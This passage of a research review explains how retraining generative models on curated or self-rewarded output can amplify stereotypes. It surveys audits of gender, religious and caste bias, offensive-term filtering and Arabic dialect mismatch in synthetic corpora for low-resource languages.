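$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\,p_t(1-p_t).$$

The share reaches 80% after five rounds, 87% after ten and 95% after twenty. Few people would notice a 55–45 preference by reading the judge's decisions. If new human text made up half of each round's data, the share would level off at about 72%. A judge with the opposite preference would push the share down past 50% and towards zero unless somebody switched it off.

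The general version comes from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They were thinking of image generators such as Midjourney, which shows users four pictures and lets them enlarge their favourite. At least one public dataset contains only the enlarged ones. If each output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, and the user picks from a large number of candidates with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, training on the chosen outputs gives

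$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}.$$

The odds between any two outputs therefore change by the same factor in every round. The odds shift faster when there are more candidates to choose from. In the toy example, the share of men would reach 86% in five rounds if the judge chose from a very large set instead of a pair.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model repeatedly retrained on selected outputs of its own, without real data, ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward. The process amounts to preference training with a restraint that weakens every round, although the model never receives the reward itself. Mixing in real data limits how far the model can drift from that data, but its outputs still end up with a higher average reward than the real data. In their test on small photographs, keeping the images that a classifier was most confident about produced new biases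 in the output.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes change too. In each round, users' tastes shift slightly towards what the model has been producing, and these new tastes guide their choice of the next training data. For instance, if speakers of Egyptian Arabic got used to formal Arabic from a chatbot, they might choose it more often, and the model would then write more of it.

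Without outside data, the system has many possible final states, and in each of them one output has replaced all the others. Wei and colleagues describe this as an initial advantage that eventually wins, but their theorem covers only an output that starts with more than three-quarters of the probability and that users already strongly favour. If enough reference data is added in every round, the system reaches the same final state from any starting point. Developers could in principle choose the reference data to keep a minimum level of variety.

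### Why judges prefer familiar text

Selection strengthens a stereotype only if the judge rates stereotyped text at least slightly higher than other text. This is likely, because both models and people tend to rate predictable text higher, and stereotyped text is often predictable.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on translation, constrained writing and maths, and found that all of them favoured their own output, in several languages. When the models repeatedly criticised and revised their own work, the text became more fluent and this favouritism grew. Larger model size and accurate external feedback reduced it. The study did not retrain the models, but a developer who uses a model to filter its own training data also relies on the model's judgement of its own output.

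*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that a model used as a judge seems to favour its own writing because it favours predictable text in general, including text by other authors. Switching to a different judge would then help only if the two models differed in which text they could easily predict. The same stereotypes may well be equally predictable to two models trained on much the same web text.

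According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who compare answers also tend to favour the one to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. A reward model that learned their choices perfectly would learn this preference too, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it. But models don't always become too uniform. In the same paper, ordinary fine-tuning left some models more varied than the text they were meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data.

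Neither paper measured social bias, and familiar text isn't necessarily stereotyped. But the words in a story about a female engineer are likely to be slightly less predictable, because there are fewer such stories. In a low-resource language, the judge has been trained on little text of any kind, so it may give a regional spelling or an ordinary dialect word as low a probability as a mistake.

### When the model rewards itself

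Self-reward removes the outside judge altogether. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analysed a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Each update raises this reward while keeping the new model close to the old one. Ignoring sampling error, the result is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+s},$$

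where $s$ is larger when the restraint is weaker. Raising every probability to a power above 1 and rescaling is the same operation as lowering the temperature. With $s = 0.43$, it is the toy example at temperature 0.7.

Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way becomes confident even if it starts out very unsure, because the effect of the initial uncertainty shrinks exponentially with each round. In the proof, a model succeeds when it gives a high probability to its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right or fair, so a model that makes 99% of engineers men does better than one that makes 70% of them men. The proof therefore doesn't support their presentation of the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

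The method makes more sense in maths, where the likeliest answer is often correct, and the paper cites experiments in which such rewards worked better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks. When a model has learned a stereotype, its likeliest answer is the stereotyped one. Actual preference training can either increase or reduce a skew, as the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues showed.

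### When a badly served group supplies less data

Selection can also happen before the model writes anything, through who uses it. If a chatbot answers badly in a dialect, people who speak that dialect may stop using it. Developers who train on users' requests and the model's replies would then have less text in that dialect for the next round of training, and the chatbot could get even worse at it.

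Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated the withdrawal of a badly served group in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. "Performative" means that a model's predictions change the data that arrives later. In their main test, models continued US news articles. Right-leaning articles stood in for the well-served group and left-leaning ones for the badly served group, which began with 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples (40%). Over three rounds, the team cut that share to 22%. Because the cuts followed a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model served either group, the experiment tests the effects of a group's withdrawal but not whether poor service would cause it.

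In each round, the latest model continued a new set of real article openings at temperature 1, and the team trained on the results. A classifier then judged the political slant of the model's continuations of 1,000 other articles, half from each side, so an even-handed model should score about 50%. The team also ran controls on human-written continuations with the same shrinking share. The right-leaning percentages for Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, were:

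| Training text | Start of each round | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Continued | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Human-written | Continued | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Model-written | Restarted | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Human-written | Restarted | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |

This experiment provides some of the best evidence for bias amplification in the strict sense, because the controls lost left-leaning articles at the same rate. Unlike the GPT-2 experiment on political slant, it can separate the effect of the model's own text from the effect of more training. After three rounds, model-written text had added 11.6 points beyond the control in continued training and 4 points in restarted training.

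The bias also grew without a low temperature, which wouldn't happen in the toy example. One explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't copy proportions exactly, so $\delta$ isn't zero. Another is that the model always chose its most likely next word in the test, which can turn a small shift in probabilities into a large shift in the text.

Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by less than two points, so it would have been a poor warning. But an automatic fluency score fell clearly in the first round, from 2.54 to 2.28 out of 3 in continued training, so a developer who checked for garbled text would have had some reason to worry.

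One comparison gives no sign that the left-leaning group's withdrawal makes the slant worse, although a loop in which users leave is plausible. With Llama 2, an older Meta model, continued training raised the right-leaning share from 58.0% to 74.0% when the left-leaning group shrank, and to 74.6% when that group kept its 40% throughout. The share rose to 70.6% when every round reused the same article openings. So most of the increase came from training on the model's own text, and the rest seems to have come from using new openings.

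Another kind of unfairness, the gap in accuracy between easy school maths questions and hard olympiad questions, shrank, but only because the models got worse overall. An auditor who measured only the gap between two dialects could mistake the same kind of decline for progress.

Adding text from a second model didn't stop the bias from growing either. When Qwen2.5 wrote half the synthetic text and Llama 3.1 the other half, the right-leaning share still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% over three rounds of continued training. This is evidence against Krutrim's hope that using several models will dilute each one's biases, at least when the models lean the same way.

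### Reweighting the training text

Wang, Cai and colleagues propose using selection to counter the bias. The model writes at least four continuations of each opening. The researchers score each continuation on fluency and on whether its content is close enough to what the human author wrote next, giving the second three times the weight. They keep the highest-scoring continuations and deliberately take more from the badly served group.

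On the news task, this method reduced bias more than four alternatives, including picking the highest-scoring continuations without the extra weight for the badly served group. On a second task, which tested whether models favour factual or creative writing, it came second to keeping all the earlier data, including the human text. Keeping the earlier data worked less well on news, where it slowed the growth of the bias but did not bring it back towards 50%.

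The remedy would be difficult to use where it is needed most. Developers need the human continuation to score a generated one, so the method depends on a supply of human text as well as careful selection. They also have to know which group each opening belongs to, which is easy for news outlets with a known slant but hard for unlabelled dialects. Wang, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed rules could introduce biases of their own. For example, a similarity score built mainly on English might be too low for good Hausa text.

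In a preliminary DPO test where preferred answers were chosen for fluency alone, the slant didn't grow. With continued training it went from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the text became more fluent. Roe and colleagues had seen traits grow under continued DPO, but their rule rewarded any change the model had already made. A fluency score doesn't inherently push the model in one direction, but in a low-resource language it could easily do so if it rated the standard dialect as more fluent than the others.

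## What audits have found: stereotypes and offensive terms

Researchers need to know how strong a stereotype is at the start to tell whether a training loop strengthens it. They measure this with audits, which are systematic checks for a defined kind of error. They can audit a model to find biases it could write into training text, or audit a generated corpus to find the ones it contains. Showing that a bias grows would require repeating the audits over several rounds of training.

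### Gender stereotypes in models

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest audits, tested 24 models for gender stereotypes in 30 European languages. It used 71,000 sentences, machine-translated from an existing English set tied to 16 stereotypes, such as the ideas that women are emotional and men are leaders.

Each sentence has a masculine and a feminine version. In Slovak, the ending of an adjective makes the difference. A man says "Som emotívny" for "I am emotional", and a woman says "Som emotívna". English adjectives have no such endings, so the team added "he said" or "she said" after the sentence. If $P_m$ and $P_f$ are the probabilities that a model gives to the two versions, adjusted for length, the masculine rate is

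$$\frac{P_m}{P_m + P_f}.$$

A rate of 0.5 means the model has no preference. In English, Aya 8B, an open multilingual model, had an average rate of 0.57 for sentences about supposedly masculine traits and 0.43 for feminine ones. In Swedish, the figures were 0.38 and 0.21. The level depends on incidental details of wording, such as how common each phrase is, so the Swedish 0.38 does not by itself show that the model treated masculine traits as feminine. Rowe and colleagues therefore rely on the difference between the two groups of sentences, which was similar in both languages (0.14 in English and 0.17 in Swedish).

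The strongest stereotypes were much the same across languages: women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, while men are leaders and are strong, tough and professional. But in three models built for European languages, the stereotype that men are childish was reversed in Czech, and the stereotype that women are social was reversed in Greek.

Stereotypes were stronger in larger models, and tuning models to follow instructions didn't reliably weaken them. Developers often choose a larger model to write synthetic text in a low-resource language, so they may get stronger stereotypes along with the better grammar.

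The audit is less informative about low-resource languages. Rowe and colleagues chose European languages partly because they have plenty of text, and the method worked worst where there was the least text. After the team removed poor translations, 3,361 sentences remained in Swedish but only 1,121 in Maltese. Translators then rated the Maltese sample so badly that the team excluded Maltese from its experiments.

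*Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) compared English with Persian, which it classes as low-resource, although Persian has far more text online than Hausa or Odia. The study prompted four models with sentence templates from four areas of life and found wider gender gaps in Persian than in English in every area. Sport had the most rigid stereotypes. Persian has no separate words for "he" and "she", so a lack of gendered pronouns does not prevent gender bias. The models also behaved less consistently in Persian, so an audit of one model in Persian is a weaker guide to the others.

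Grammar affects where a stereotype can appear. In *Examining the Cultural Encoding of Gender Bias in LLMs*, Oppong, Nigatu and Okolo (2025) tested translation, sentence completion and image generation in Amharic, an Ethiopian language that marks gender in its grammar, and Twi, a Ghanaian language that doesn't. A model writing Amharic must often pick a gender where a model writing Twi can leave it open, so the same stereotype could appear more often in generated Amharic. But Ethiopia and Ghana also differ in culture and religion, which Oppong and colleagues expect to affect bias too, so a difference in bias between the languages wouldn't show that grammar caused it.

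### Stereotypes about a language's own speakers

The strongest evidence that stereotypes get worse in low-resource languages comes from DebateBias-8K, a set of 8,400 prompts in seven languages. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) used these prompts to have a model write debates between a reform-minded expert from a "modern" region and a conservative one from a "stereotyped" region. The model had to choose each expert's group from Westerners, Arabs, Indians, South Asians and Africans. The debates were about women's rights, religion, terrorism and "backwardness", meaning poverty and lack of development.

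The team randomized the order of the groups each time and collected 900 debates per model, language and topic. It estimated that an unbiased model would give each group the stereotyped role about 20% of the time. That baseline is approximate because Indians are also South Asians.

In debates about backwardness, GPT-4o gave Africans the stereotyped role in 58.4% of cases in English and 77.3% in Nigerian Pidgin. For DeepSeek-Chat, the share was 40.4% in English, 55.7% in Swahili and 72.2% in Pidgin. Bad translation is unlikely to explain the Pidgin results, because when the team translated a sample of the prompts back into English, the Pidgin ones were almost identical in meaning to the originals.

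Saeed and colleagues' claim in their abstract that biases "grow sharply" in lower-resource languages holds for only some models and topics. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave Africans the stereotyped role in only 7% of the Pidgin debates about backwardness. In debates about terrorism, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat gave Arabs the stereotyped role so often in English that the rates had little room to rise. GPT-4o's rate was 89.3% in English, 89.5% in Swahili and 84.4% in Pidgin, while DeepSeek-Chat's fell from 99.2% in English to 87.3% in Swahili and 91.8% in Pidgin.

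The models also stereotyped different groups in different languages. In debates about religion, Llama 3 gave the stereotyped role to Arabs 94.8% of the time in English, but in Hindi it gave the role to Indians 62.1% of the time. As with Africans in Pidgin and Swahili, people who speak the language were given the role more often. If ordinary generated text follows the same pattern, a corpus meant to help a community could teach the next model demeaning ideas about it.

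The prompts don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary text, because they require the model to name a stereotyped group, which nobody writing a corpus of children's stories would ask for. Saeed and colleagues suggest repeating the test with neutral labels such as "Expert A" and "Expert B". *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90% of the sentences generated with a GPT model were potentially biased. That figure doesn't measure how common bias is in ordinary text either, because the researchers set out to produce biased sentences.

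### Why translated tests can mislead

Another audit, *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026), seems to point the opposite way. Kumar tested ten open models in English and seven other languages, and every model had a lower average stereotype score in each of the other languages than in English. In Swahili, the only low-resource language in the set, models preferred the stereotyped option in 51% of cases, compared with 63% in English. Kumar's further tests show why it would be unsafe to conclude from this result that the models had almost no bias in Swahili.

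The test has 362 English items, mostly from two widely used collections, StereoSet and BBQ. In one item, a nurse finishes a night shift, and the model compares a sentence saying that she was exhausted with one saying that he was. The score is a ratio like the masculine rate, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Kumar translated the items with Google Translate and removed 37 translations whose two options had become identical. Fourteen of these were in Swahili, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

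Translation changes the wording as well as the language, and new wording alone can change a score. To measure this effect, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, then tested the models again in English. The average score typically changed by 0.008, which Kumar calls the noise floor. The drop from English to Spanish was 0.007, so it could easily be noise. The drops in Korean (0.026), Swahili (0.029) and Hindi (0.030) were clearly larger than rewording alone would produce.

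Even a real drop in the average doesn't mean that a model is fairer. A model that scores 0.62 on half the items and 0.38 on the other half averages 0.5, yet it has a clear preference on every item. Kumar found a similar pattern. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in most other languages, so preferences there were about as strong as in English. The distance was only 0.08 in Hindi, which Kumar attributes to longer sentences diluting the effect of a single word.

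The items on which the models had those preferences changed. An item's original English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording in English, but only 0.23 with its score after translation into another language. In Swahili, models chose the same option as in English 54% of the time, barely more than chance.

Translation errors explain part of this. The name "Ebony", for instance, was translated as the word for the wood. Kumar had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge all the translations, and it rated 69% as fully preserving the contrast between the two options. Among those translations, the correlation rose only to 0.27. The drop stayed clear in Hindi but shrank in Swahili.

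The scores could also be unreliable outside English. Kumar checked this by rewording the Hindi and Spanish items within each language. Scores on the original and reworded items correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. The rewordings were light and kept the key words, so this was a less demanding test than translation. Still, the models seem to have stable preferences in these two languages that differ from their English ones. Kumar did not run this check in Swahili, where the weak match with English could partly be noise.

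The two remaining explanations are that the models learned different stereotypes in each language, or that an accurate translation no longer expresses a stereotype local people would recognise. Reaj and colleagues found signs of the second problem in Bengali. They translated 100 biased English sentences and 100 biased Chinese ones, and one member of the team judged that 24% of the English sentences and 33% of the Chinese ones were still biased and made sense in Bengali. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a translated test can consist largely of stereotypes that matter little to the people it is supposed to protect.

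Kumar recommends that audits report a noise floor and how well individual items carry over between languages. Tests also need enough items to detect small shifts. With about 360 items per language, Kumar's method detected an artificial shift of 0.02 only 19% of the time, and detecting one reliably would take about 850. Simple programming mistakes can distort results even more. StereoSet's public release uses 0 to mark the anti-stereotyped option, which is easy to read backwards. When Kumar deliberately reintroduced this misreading and a similar labelling mistake in BBQ, English appeared slightly anti-stereotyped and every drop looked like noise.

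EuroGEST also relies on translated sentences and has no noise floor. Its main finding is less vulnerable to these problems than a comparison of averages, because it depends on the difference between masculine and feminine traits within each language. EuroGEST could still miss local stereotypes outside the original 16.

So it remains unclear whether models are more biased in low-resource languages. The Persian and Pidgin results suggest that they can be, while Kumar's lower averages can't show that they are less biased. The methods also measured different things. Saeed and colleagues looked at the roles that models gave people, while Kumar looked at which sentences models assigned a higher probability.

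Measuring how much bias grows as a model repeatedly trains on its own text would be easier in one respect, because a team could give the model the same Swahili test items after every round and would not need to compare Swahili with English. But the team would need items that reflect stereotypes Swahili speakers recognise, and an estimate of how much the score varies by chance between training runs.

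### Word associations in generated Hindi

The most detailed figures on generated text come from BhashaKritika, the 540-billion-token corpus that Krutrim built for Indian languages. Manoj and colleagues audited its Hindi text with the word-embedding association test, or WEAT. A word embedding is a list of numbers that software learns for a word from the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. If "office" tends to appear in the same kinds of sentences as "man", and "kitchen" in the same kinds as "woman", the words in each pair will have similar embeddings.

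WEAT compares two pairs of word lists. In the gender test, $X$ contains career words, $Y$ family words, $A$ male words and $B$ female words. For each word $w$ in $X$ or $Y$, the test calculates

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b),$$

where the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The result is positive if $w$ is closer to the male words than to the female ones. The effect size is then

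$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w,A,B)}.$$

A score of zero means that career and family words lean equally towards men, and the maximum is about 2. Manoj and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a strong stereotype. Their printed formula has sums instead of means in the numerator, but their results fit the standard version.

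The researchers calculated separate scores for seven styles of text, using a million texts in each. The religion scores measure whether negative words such as "violent" are closer to Islamic words such as "mosque", and whether positive words such as "peaceful" are closer to Hindu words such as "temple".

| Style of Hindi text | Gender effect size | Religion effect size |
|---|---|---|
| How-to guides | 0.92 | 1.73 |
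| Blog posts | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| Articles in the voice of a persona | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Textbooks | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Reddit-style posts | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Translations from English | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| Stories | 1.58 | 0.91 |

All fourteen scores are in the stereotypical direction, and ten are above 1. The style of writing made a large difference. Stories had the strongest gender stereotypes, perhaps because they contain more families and invented characters whose gender the model has to assign. How-to guides had the weakest gender stereotypes but the strongest religious ones, so an audit of a single style could make a corpus look much better or worse than it is.

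The ranking also depends on whether the figures are divided by the spread of the scores. Without that division, blog posts would have the strongest religious stereotypes (1.02) and how-to guides would come third (0.91), just behind textbooks. The guides' associations were weaker on average but more uniform, which raises their effect size.

The persona texts show that gender stereotypes are hard to prevent with instructions. Manoj and colleagues had a model invent personas and told it to keep the descriptions gender-neutral, especially for jobs such as teaching and health care. Articles written in the voice of these personas still scored 1.15 for gender. However, the instruction applied only to the descriptions, so the model could still bring in gender when it wrote the articles.

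Some of the gender scores come from the word lists rather than from stereotypes. The family list includes the Hindi words for "housewife" and "motherhood", which are female by definition, and the career list includes *sahib*, a title for a man. Even a fair corpus would link these words to one gender. Other choices don't suit Hindi grammar. The pronoun *vah* means both "he" and "she" and appears on both the male and female lists. The possessives *uska* and *uski* are listed as "his" and "her", but their endings match the gender of the thing owned, not the owner, so scores that use them partly measure grammatical gender.

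The lists are the same for every style, so these flaws can't easily explain why stories score so much higher than how-to guides. But the flaws do make the absolute scores hard to interpret. Without a comparison with human text, a gender score of 1.17 for textbooks doesn't show that the model added any stereotype, or even that it wrote a more stereotyped textbook than a person would have.

### Generated text against its web sources

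Manoj and colleagues made such a comparison for religion, caste and race, but not for gender. They produced much of BhashaKritika by giving a model web pages and prompting it to write something new based on each one, so they could score the pages and the generated text separately.

| Stereotype | Web sources | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, in textbooks | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| Caste | 1.11 | 0.71 |
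| Race | 1.46 | 1.29 |

The generated textbooks scored lower than the web pages on all three, which is evidence that generating text does not always add bias. By this measure, a developer who replaced the web pages with the textbooks would be training on less prejudiced text.

In the word-by-word results for religion, the ten negative words' total lean towards Islamic words fell by about half, from 0.90 to 0.46. "Extremist" went from 0.22 to 0.12, for example, and "terrorist" from 0.11 to 0.05. But the ten positive words' total lean towards Hindu words barely changed, falling from 0.46 to 0.44. One would expect this difference if safety tuning had taught the model to avoid hostile statements about a religion, since praise for another religion rarely looks like a safety problem.

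The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the team gives no margins of error and the score for generated textbooks varied from 1.14 in this comparison to 1.30 in the comparison of styles and 1.34 at the start of a small experiment on reducing bias. With either of the higher figures, the drop from 1.43 would be less than half as large. In that experiment, the team replaced about 20 biased examples for each term with examples that reversed the stereotype, and the score fell from 1.34 to 1.29. Scores varied much more than that between samples, so the drop could be due to chance.

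The improvement for race is doubtful for a different reason. Before the division by the spread, the score barely moved, from 0.79 to 0.77.

It is also unclear whether a model trained on the corpus would have weaker stereotypes. Manoj and colleagues trained small models on BhashaKritika and on web text, but compared them on ordinary benchmarks, not on bias. The comparison covers only one step, from human text to generated text. In later rounds of a loop, the source text might itself be generated, and a model that removed the most obvious hostility in the first round might have little left to remove.

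### Keyword filters for offensive terms

Toxicity stayed level or fell when Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained GPT-2 on data that included its own output. Offensive terms can still do harm without becoming more common, because even a constant rate would put more insults into each new batch of training text.

Manoj and colleagues screened BhashaKritika with lists of unacceptable words and rejected any text that contained even one of them. The filter rejected 1.13% of the texts overall, including 5.32% in Punjabi, 1.75% in Bengali, 1.05% in Hindi and 0.22% in Malayalam. The Punjabi rate may be higher because more of the text was offensive, or because the Punjabi list was longer or had more words that are only sometimes offensive. The team acknowledges that the lists are incomplete and that words whose meaning depends on context cause some false positives. It doesn't report how many false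 positives there were or how many offensive texts the filter missed, so the rates don't measure how much of the text was offensive.

A word list can't determine whether a caste name is being used as an insult. The team's list for measuring caste bias includes Chamar, which is both the official name of a community and a common insult. Rejecting the word would remove text that names the community from the training data, including what its members wrote about themselves, while allowing it would let the insult through. Such filters can also mistake ordinary dialect for abuse and remove it.

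A classifier that reads whole sentences could in principle do better, but it needs suitable training data. Reaj and colleagues trained one to detect gender bias using a Chinese collection, and it was right 81% of the time on Chinese text. They then ran it on 7,340 Bengali YouTube comments, and it flagged 343. The team checked 100 of those and found that only 36 were biased, so a developer using the classifier as a filter would have discarded nearly two harmless comments for every biased one. A second scorer, trained on sentences from a GPT model, did worse, with 21 biased comments among the 100 it scored highest.

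### One flagged sample in 500

Human reviewers can judge words in context. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 9.5 million synthetic examples in English and 13 Indian languages. About 7.3 million are English reasoning exercises and their translations. For most of the other 2.15 million, a large model wrote questions, answers, stories and dialogues based on Wikipedia articles. Native speakers checked 500 samples for problematic content, a category that included harmful stereotypes, and flagged one.

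The observed rate is 0.2%, but a sample of 500 can't establish a rate that low very precisely. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding no more than one problem in 500 random samples is

$$(1-p)^{500} + 500\,p\,(1-p)^{499}.$$

This probability falls to 2.5% when $p$ is about 1.1%, the upper end of the usual 95% range. In the 2.15 million generated examples, a rate of 0.2% would mean about 4,300 problematic texts, and a rate of 1.1% about 24,000.

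The results are less certain for individual languages. Reviewers checked texts in only five of the 13 Indian languages (Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi). They checked 100 texts per type of task in each, so the 500 samples probably included 100 from each language. If none of a language's 100 texts were flagged, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Nobody reviewed texts in the other eight languages, which include Odia and Nepali, so the results for those languages are extrapolations.

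The low rate is probably also due to the choice of material. Chitale and colleagues note that the prompts and topics were harmless, so they expected few or no toxic texts. The result is good evidence that a capable model seldom writes openly offensive text when asked to reason about a Wikipedia article. The rate could be very different in a corpus of social media posts or arguments.

The choice of reviewers also matters. The 15 people who checked the collection were all graduates and came from eight Indian states. Chitale and colleagues report the reviewers' age, gender and education but not their caste or religion. Someone from outside a community may not know which of its names has become an insult, and with only about three reviewers per language, there might be nobody from that community to ask.

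Reviewers who read texts one at a time can also miss stereotypes that show only across many texts. A collection could pass their review and still have a WEAT gender score as high as the 1.58 for BhashaKritika's stories. An audit needs both WEAT and individual review, because WEAT can't identify the one text in 500 that contains an insult.

Chitale and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the same material, which would be a cheap way to check the languages that the human reviewers didn't cover. Its ratings matched the reviewers' 96% to 98% of the time on toxicity, compared with 45% to 60% on fluency and on whether a speaker in a dialogue stayed in character. The researchers take this as a sign that model judges are reliable for objective qualities such as toxicity. But when people flag only one text in 500, a judge that approved everything would agree with them 99.8% of the time. The high agreement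 on toxicity is therefore almost no evidence that GPT-4o would recognise an insult in Assamese. Testing that would require texts that Assamese speakers had already identified as offensive.

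## What audits have found: dialect mismatch

A text can be free of stereotypes and insults and still be in the wrong variety of a language. If a developer labels an answer in formal Arabic as Egyptian and trains the next model on it, that model has one more example of formal Arabic presented as the way Egyptians talk.

### A written standard beside spoken dialects

Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing and regional dialects for everyday conversation, a division linguists call diglossia. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody speaks the standard as a first language and that many people with little schooling aren't proficient in it. It cites a comparison of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic to Spanish and Romanian. In one of its examples, "I didn't see that glass of water", the standard, Egyptian and Jordanian versions have no words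 in common.

The dialects also lack a fixed spelling. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes how people write them in Arabic script, Latin letters or a mixture, and often spell words as they pronounce them. A dialect word that is already rare in a model's training text can therefore be split among several spellings, each even rarer. Standard Arabic has fixed spellings and dominates formal writing, so a model trains on far more consistent examples of it.

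### How often models answer in the standard

*Palm* (2025) reports how often models answered in dialect when instructed in an Arabic dialect. The highest rate was 10.6%, for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The rate was 8.3% for GPT-4o and only 2.2% for Jais, a model built for Arabic. About nine in ten answers were in standard Arabic. But a person who writes in dialect may not mind a formal answer, so naming the dialect in the prompt is a fairer test.

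Robinson and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on nine models, using the dialects of eight countries. They scored each answer $y$ with two classifiers:

$$\text{ADI2}(y) = D(y) \times P(C \mid y).$$

$D(y)$ runs from 0 for pure standard Arabic to 1 for pure dialect, and $P(C \mid y)$ is the estimated probability that the answer is in the dialect of country $C$. An answer with a dialect level of 0.8 and a 60% chance of being Egyptian scores 0.48. When the prompt was in dialect, almost all average scores were below 0.5. When the prompt was in English and named the dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects.

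These scores understate how often the models got the dialect right, because many sentences are correct in several countries. Robinson and colleagues cite a study in which 66% of a dialect classifier's supposed errors weren't errors. But native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic who rated some of the answers also found that the chatbots mostly wrote in the wrong variety, though fluently.

The latest audit found much better results for Egyptian. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, had models translate English into named dialects. For four of the models, they rated 100 Egyptian translations by hand, scoring meaning and dialect separately out of 100.

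| Model | Meaning | Egyptian dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Command R | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 93.0 | 36.4 |

EuroLLM preserved the meaning nearly as well as the others but usually missed the dialect, so its translations would have passed a check of meaning alone. *Alexandria* (2026), a translation dataset for Arabic dialects, also scores meaning and dialect separately. Under its rules, a perfect translation into Standard Arabic gets 5 for meaning but only 1 or 2 for dialect if the request was for Moroccan Arabic.

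Good results in Egyptian may not carry over to other dialects. Jon and colleagues found that even the best models scored low on automatic metrics in Algerian, Iraqi, Yemeni and Libyan. They also warn that the models may have seen the test sentences in training. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test in several dialects, native speakers rated the authenticity of 120 Egyptian translations at an average of 4.59 out of 5, but nobody rated the other dialects this way.

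These figures all describe models, and audits of finished dialect corpora can be much less detailed. For *LLM-to-Speech* (2026), developers had Gemini and Claude write a corpus in Egyptian Arabic and told them to avoid standard Arabic. They checked the text by hand and judged it consistently Egyptian, but they don't report what share of it was in the wrong variety.

### Why models fall back on the standard

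Lack of ability only partly explains why models fail to answer in dialect. Robinson and colleagues found that models translated from dialects into English better than in the other direction, and that their fluency didn't measurably drop when they did write in dialect. The models seem to treat the standard variety as the default. One team member needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic.

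The standard's dominance in written Arabic would be enough to create such a default. Robinson and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning strengthens it, because the examples of good answers are usually formal. In their tests, two of Cohere's Command models matched the user's dialect better before fine-tuning than after, but Llama 3.1 did about equally well before and after. The weakest of three models scored better on every type of text tested when it was given five example answers in the right dialect.

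The wording of the prompt also affects translation quality. When Jon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to translate into "Arabic", its Egyptian score was 32.5 on chrF, which measures character overlap. Naming Egyptian in the prompt raised the score to 52.2, and naming Tunisian raised the Tunisian score from 25.3 to 36.1. A developer who asks only for "Arabic" should therefore expect a corpus in Modern Standard Arabic. Naming the dialect can also lower the score, as it did for Omani, from 50.7 to 46.9.

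Fine-tuning on dialect text may also help. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), native speakers gave a model trained on synthetic Saudi text 68.8% for dialect correctness, compared with about 28% for two other models. The speakers didn't rate the base model before this training, so some of the difference may come from the base model.

### Prestige drift

Zaghouani argues that the tools that help people build dialect resources can also erase the dialects. A language model can draft dictionary entries, sort large collections and suggest labels for a person to check. But it may also replace dialect words with standard ones and make varied spellings uniform, and later models may train on its output.

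He calls the gradual replacement of dialect features by their prestigious equivalents "prestige drift". For example, Tunisian Arabic marks the future with *besh*, while Standard Arabic uses *sawfa*. A single *sawfa* in a Tunisian story would hardly matter, but if each round of editing or generation replaced a few more instances of *besh*, the corpus could lose the word without anyone noticing a sudden change.

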